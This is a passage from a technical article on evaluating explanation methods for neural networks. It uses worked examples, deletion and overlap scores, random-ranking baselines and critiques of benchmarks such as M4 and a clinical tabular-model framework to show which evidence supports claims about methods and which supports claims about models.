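Averaged over the two models, E has an overlap of 0.65 and M only 0.45, because M correctly shows that B uses the background. A researcher who ranked methods by overlap would therefore choose E, which ignores the model. This mistake is the first of Ju and colleagues' logic traps.

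If the researcher then used E to compare the models, both would score 0.65 and seem to rely on the animal equally. With M, their scores differ by 0.50. Averaging the two methods' scores gives 0.675 for A and 0.425 for B, a difference of 0.25, which matches neither method's result.

A deletion test on model A alone would not reveal E's failure, which appears only on B. E scores 0.60 on A, almost the same as M, because A happens to use what E always marks.

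Even M's overlap scores show only that A relies on the animal more than B does. To show that A is easier to understand, the researcher would have to ask people to predict the outputs of both models.

### A procedure in six steps

The example suggests the following procedure.

1. State the claim in one sentence. "M describes these models more accurately than E" is about methods, while "A relies on the animal more than B" is about models.
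2. Write down what varies and what stays fixed, including the photographs and the method's settings.
3. Choose a reference that suits the claim. Outlines drawn by people can serve only in the comparison of models. For a claim about methods, say which faithfulness criterion applies and why.
4. Test the explanation method on every model in the comparison.
5. Repeat the comparison of models with a second method that has passed the same test and works in a different way.
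6. Report the score for every combination, together with the interaction between method and model.

A benchmark can't replace the fourth step. A method that succeeds on the handcrafted networks of *XAI-Units*, for example, may still fail on a large image classifier. *XAI-Units* doesn't claim to rank methods definitively.

The fifth step guards against faults that the test missed. In the example, E fails on B, so the researcher would have to find another method. Two gradient-based methods would be a weak pair because both could go wrong on a network with very noisy gradients.

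The interaction in the last step is the difference between the models under one method minus the difference under the other. For the overlap scores it is

$$(0.70 - 0.20) - (0.65 - 0.65) = 0.50$$

An interaction near 0 would mean that the two methods agree on how far apart the models are. Here the whole difference between the models depends on the choice of method. We can tell which method to believe from the deletion scores, but not from the interaction. E's deletion score on B is barely better than that of a random ranking.

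All this concerns two particular networks. If the claim is about two architectures or two training methods, the researcher needs several networks of each kind, because networks trained the same way can also differ from each other.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, used a crossed design to study explanations of a model's uncertainty. They ran a network several times on the same input, randomly switching off different parts on each run, and took the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. They did this with two techniques: dropout, which switches off units, and dropconnect, which switches off single connections. An attribution method then explained each run, and the variance of a feature's attribution across the runs gave its contribution to the uncertainty. The choice between dropout and dropconnect changes the model, and the choice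 of attribution method changes the explanation.

Schiller and colleagues report the effects of the technique and the attribution method separately. Dropconnect did better than dropout on most of their eight metrics. Gradient-based methods did better than perturbation-based ones at giving similar explanations when the random seed changes and at reflecting uncertainty that the experimenters had deliberately added. But they also combine the metrics into one overall score for each pairing, and that score can't show whether the technique or the attribution method is responsible for the result. If dropconnect gives more repeatable explanations, for instance, the reason may be that the model's own outputs vary less from run to run.

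### Deletion scores on different models

The raw deletion scores of two models may differ for reasons unrelated to the explanations. One reason is confidence, since a probability of 0.95 for the chosen class can fall further than one that starts at 0.60. Another is robustness, since removing a few arbitrary patches severely disrupts some networks' predictions but has little effect on others.

Robustness can account for most of a score. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes random rankings in its results for the image classifier ResNet-50. The first column of scores below is the average fall in probability when the most relevant pixels are removed first. The second is that fall minus the average fall when the least relevant pixels are removed first. Higher is better in both.

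| Ranking | Most relevant first | Difference between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 |

A random ranking gets about 95 per cent of GradCAM's score in the first column. Without the random row, a reader might take 0.628 as evidence of a good explanation, when most of it reflects how poorly ResNet-50 handles missing pixels. Taking the difference between the two orders largely removes this effect, because both curves come from the same network, and random rankings then score almost zero.

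The simplest correction is to compute the score of a random ranking on each model and subtract it:

$$s_{\text{above}}(\text{method}, f) = s(\text{method}, f) - s(\text{random}, f)$$

The baseline has to be a random order, not just any uninformative heatmap. Li, Du and colleagues also tried a constant heatmap, which scored 0 in the first column, so even a random ranking would look excellent compared with it.

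Subtracting the baseline doesn't make scores fully comparable between models. Suppose two models, again invented, give these results.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average fall with a random ranking | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average fall with the method | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Fall above the random ranking | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Share of the possible improvement | 23% | 40% |

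D has the higher raw score, but C has the higher corrected score. The probability can't fall by more than its original value, so a method could gain at most 0.20 over the random ranking on D and 0.65 on C. Dividing each corrected score by its limit puts D ahead again.

The baseline is therefore good evidence of whether a method beats chance on a given model, but weak evidence about small differences between models. In the two-by-two example, E clearly fails on B with a score of 0.05, since M's 0.60 shows that a much higher score was possible. M's scores of 0.62 and 0.60 on the two models should count as equal.

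### When the method has to come first

The two-by-two example supports the rule in Li and colleagues' survey that researchers must show a method is trustworthy before using it to compare models. Comparing A and B using E hides the difference between them.

The rule applies only to comparisons made through explanations. Without a heatmap, a researcher can count the leaves of two decision trees, ask people to predict two models' outputs from the inputs alone, or paste the animals onto new backgrounds to see which classifier changes its answers. According to the survey, people can understand a small rule set, a shallow decision tree or a sparse linear model just by looking at the model.

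Faithfulness is a prerequisite for *measuring* interpretability through explanations. *M4* describes it more broadly, as "a prerequisite for interpretability". That can't be right if interpretability is a property of the model, because applying a bad explanation method doesn't make the model harder to understand.

Some measures that don't use heatmaps need a similar check. Gao and colleagues' circuit sizes, for example, depend on a pruning procedure. The rule should therefore cover any procedure whose mistakes could favour one of the models.

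The survey also says that a trustworthy method should be faithful to "arbitrary deep models". No set of tests could establish that. To compare models A and B, a study only needs the method to be faithful to those two, but it has to test the method on both.

Sometimes the method changes from one model to the next. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to convolutional networks and transformers. The propagation rules they used for convolutional networks don't work on transformers, so they had to use another rule there. A good result on a convolutional network is therefore evidence about a different procedure from the one they ran on the transformer, although both have the same name.

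The rule is too strict in one respect. If a method understated the overlap by 0.10 on both A and B, it would be inaccurate but would still rank the models correctly. A researcher could rely on that ranking only after testing the method on both models, so the fourth step of the procedure would still be necessary.

### A composite score for hospital models

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) combines both kinds of test into one number. The framework is meant for choosing medical models, and it rates general-purpose models that make predictions from tables such as patient records. Interpretability is one of six dimensions and has four parts, each scored out of 10 and weighted 5, 4, 5 and 5, for a maximum of 190.

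| Part | What it is meant to measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance clarity | Whether the important features are those clinicians would expect | The model, if the explanations are faithful; otherwise only their plausibility |
| Model transparency | How complex the model is, allowing for any built-in explanations | The model |
| Explanation consistency | Whether similar patients get similar explanations | The method and the model together |
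| Local interpretability | How accurately SHAP or LIME describes the model's individual predictions | The method, on this model |

Adding these parts can hide the difference that matters most to a clinician. Suppose two models had the following scores.

| Part | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance clarity | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Model transparency | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explanation consistency | 5 | 10 | 10 |
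| Local interpretability | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | 131 | 131 |

The total is 131 for both models. The explanations of model X include the blood values a doctor would expect but describe the model badly, which makes them the plausible but unfaithful kind that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. The explanations of model Y are accurate, and they show that the model relies on something a doctor would not expect. A hospital should investigate Y's reasoning before using the model, but it doesn't yet know what X's reasoning is.

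The published scores don't yet have this problem, because Lotfian Delouee and colleagues haven't measured the four parts. They start every part at 10 and subtract a point for each relevant design property a model lacks. All four interpretability parts depend only on whether the model has "explainability tools", so they always change together. A model scores 190 with such tools and 171 without them. Of the eight models in the main comparison, SAINT scores 190 and the other seven score 171.

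The score of 171 is 90 per cent of the maximum, which looks high for a model that has no explainability tools according to the framework. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues say that a 10 means only that they found no relevant limitation in the design. They describe their scores as estimates, not substitutes for measurement, and leave the measurements to future work.

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues first gave TabPFN v2 a 10 on all four parts of its score. They lowered every part to 9 after finding four papers reporting that the model has no explanation mechanism of its own and depends on post-hoc tools. The change makes sense for transparency, which takes built-in explanations into account, but makes little sense for the part about SHAP and LIME, because a model's need for such tools doesn't make them less accurate.

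The framework also adds the interpretability score to the scores for the other five dimensions to get a total. SAINT has the best interpretability score but ranks sixth of the eight models for detecting iron deficiency and last for predicting heart failure, mainly because it scales badly. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues advise readers to look at the six dimensions before the total. The same advice would apply to the four parts of interpretability once someone has measured them. Agreement with clinicians should count as evidence about a model only if the explanations have first proved accurate on that model.

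### How far rankings change in large benchmarks

Two large benchmarks apply many methods to many models. *M4* covers nine image classifiers and five language models. For each model, it standardises five faithfulness scores across the methods, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sums them for each method. These are the totals for three methods on the convolutional networks.

| Network | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradCAM |
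|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.62 |
| VGG16 | 3.8 | 1.4 | −5.2 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.54 | −0.67 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.6 | −1.1 | −0.53 |

Each method ranks first on at least one network, and the top-ranked method differs even within the ResNet family. SmoothGrad ranks last on all five language models, and Li, Du and colleagues suspect this is because the amount of noise it adds is hard to tune for text.

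Some of this instability comes from the way they combine the scores. One of the five measures whether the heatmap highlights a patch that the experimenters added to the images. On ResNet-50, the three methods score 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998, which is practically a tie. Standardising turns these tiny gaps into about 1.2 standard deviations each, giving them as much weight as a real difference. Recalculating the totals from the published figures without this score puts SmoothGrad first at about 0.5, with GradCAM near 0.

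Standardising within each model also makes it impossible to compare models, because the totals in each row add up to roughly 0 however well or badly the methods describe that network.

Another of the five scores is Consensus, the similarity between one model's heatmap and the average over many models. *M4* uses this test of models to compare methods. Method E from the two-by-two example would get a perfect 1, because its heatmap is the same for every model. If M's heatmaps for A and B were equally strong and didn't overlap, each would have a similarity of about 0.71 to their average. M would score lower than E because its heatmaps show a real difference between the models.

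Li, Du and colleagues also use their benchmark to compare models. They measure how much each faithfulness score varies between methods on a given model, and suggest that this variation roughly indicates how difficult the model is to explain. VGG16 varies the most on almost every score. In the two-by-two example, the deletion scores differ by 0.02 on A and 0.55 on B, so B would count as much harder to explain. Yet M explains B about as well as it explains A, and the gap on B exists only because the study included E. Li, Du and colleagues recognise that low variation could also mean that every method fails, but they rule this out because they chose methods suited to their models.

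Klein and colleagues tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, medical images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (shapes represented as sets of points). They analysed ranks because they consider the raw scores too hard to interpret and compare. The rankings depended heavily on the metric. On images, a transformer method that combines attention weights with relevance propagation ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another. For four of the methods, agreement between metrics was significantly above chance in only about 27 per cent of cases. However, each significance test used at most 11 metrics, so it could have missed moderate agreement.

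The rankings also depended on the kind of data. LIME had the worst average rank for faithfulness on images and the best on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute this partly to point clouds having far fewer dimensions and partly to the difficulty of dividing an image into suitable patches.

The rankings were more stable between models, however, than the *M4* results suggest. Klein and colleagues found that they usually carried over from one architecture to another, except for those of relevance propagation and the methods related to GradCAM. This is encouraging for someone choosing a method to try first, and it is based on many more methods and metrics than the table above.

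But a stable ranking doesn't mean a method works on every model. By deletion score, M comes first and E second on both A and B, so the ranking is the same even though E fails on B. Klein and colleagues say their benchmark compares methods with one another and doesn't establish whether any of them is faithful in general. A researcher who picks the top-ranked method still has to test it against a random ranking on the models in the study.

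### Which evidence supports which claim

The table assumes that the researcher has stated what an explanation is supposed to mean and has chosen the faithfulness test to match.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| This method describes this model accurately | Tests against the model's behaviour, with a random ranking as the baseline | Agreement with human labels; ratings |
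| This method is more accurate than another across models | The same tests on models that work in different ways, reported model by model | A ranking from one model; an average over all models |
| Model A relies on the object more than model B | Changing the object and the background separately; or overlap scores, if the method passes its tests on both models | Overlap scores from a method tested only on A |
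| Model A has fewer parts than model B | The same count for both, with a check on any procedure that selects the parts | Heatmaps |
| People can predict model A better than model B | People's predictions of both models, compared with what they could guess from the input | Size; accuracy; overlap scores |
| People find these explanations convincing | Ratings | Deletion scores |
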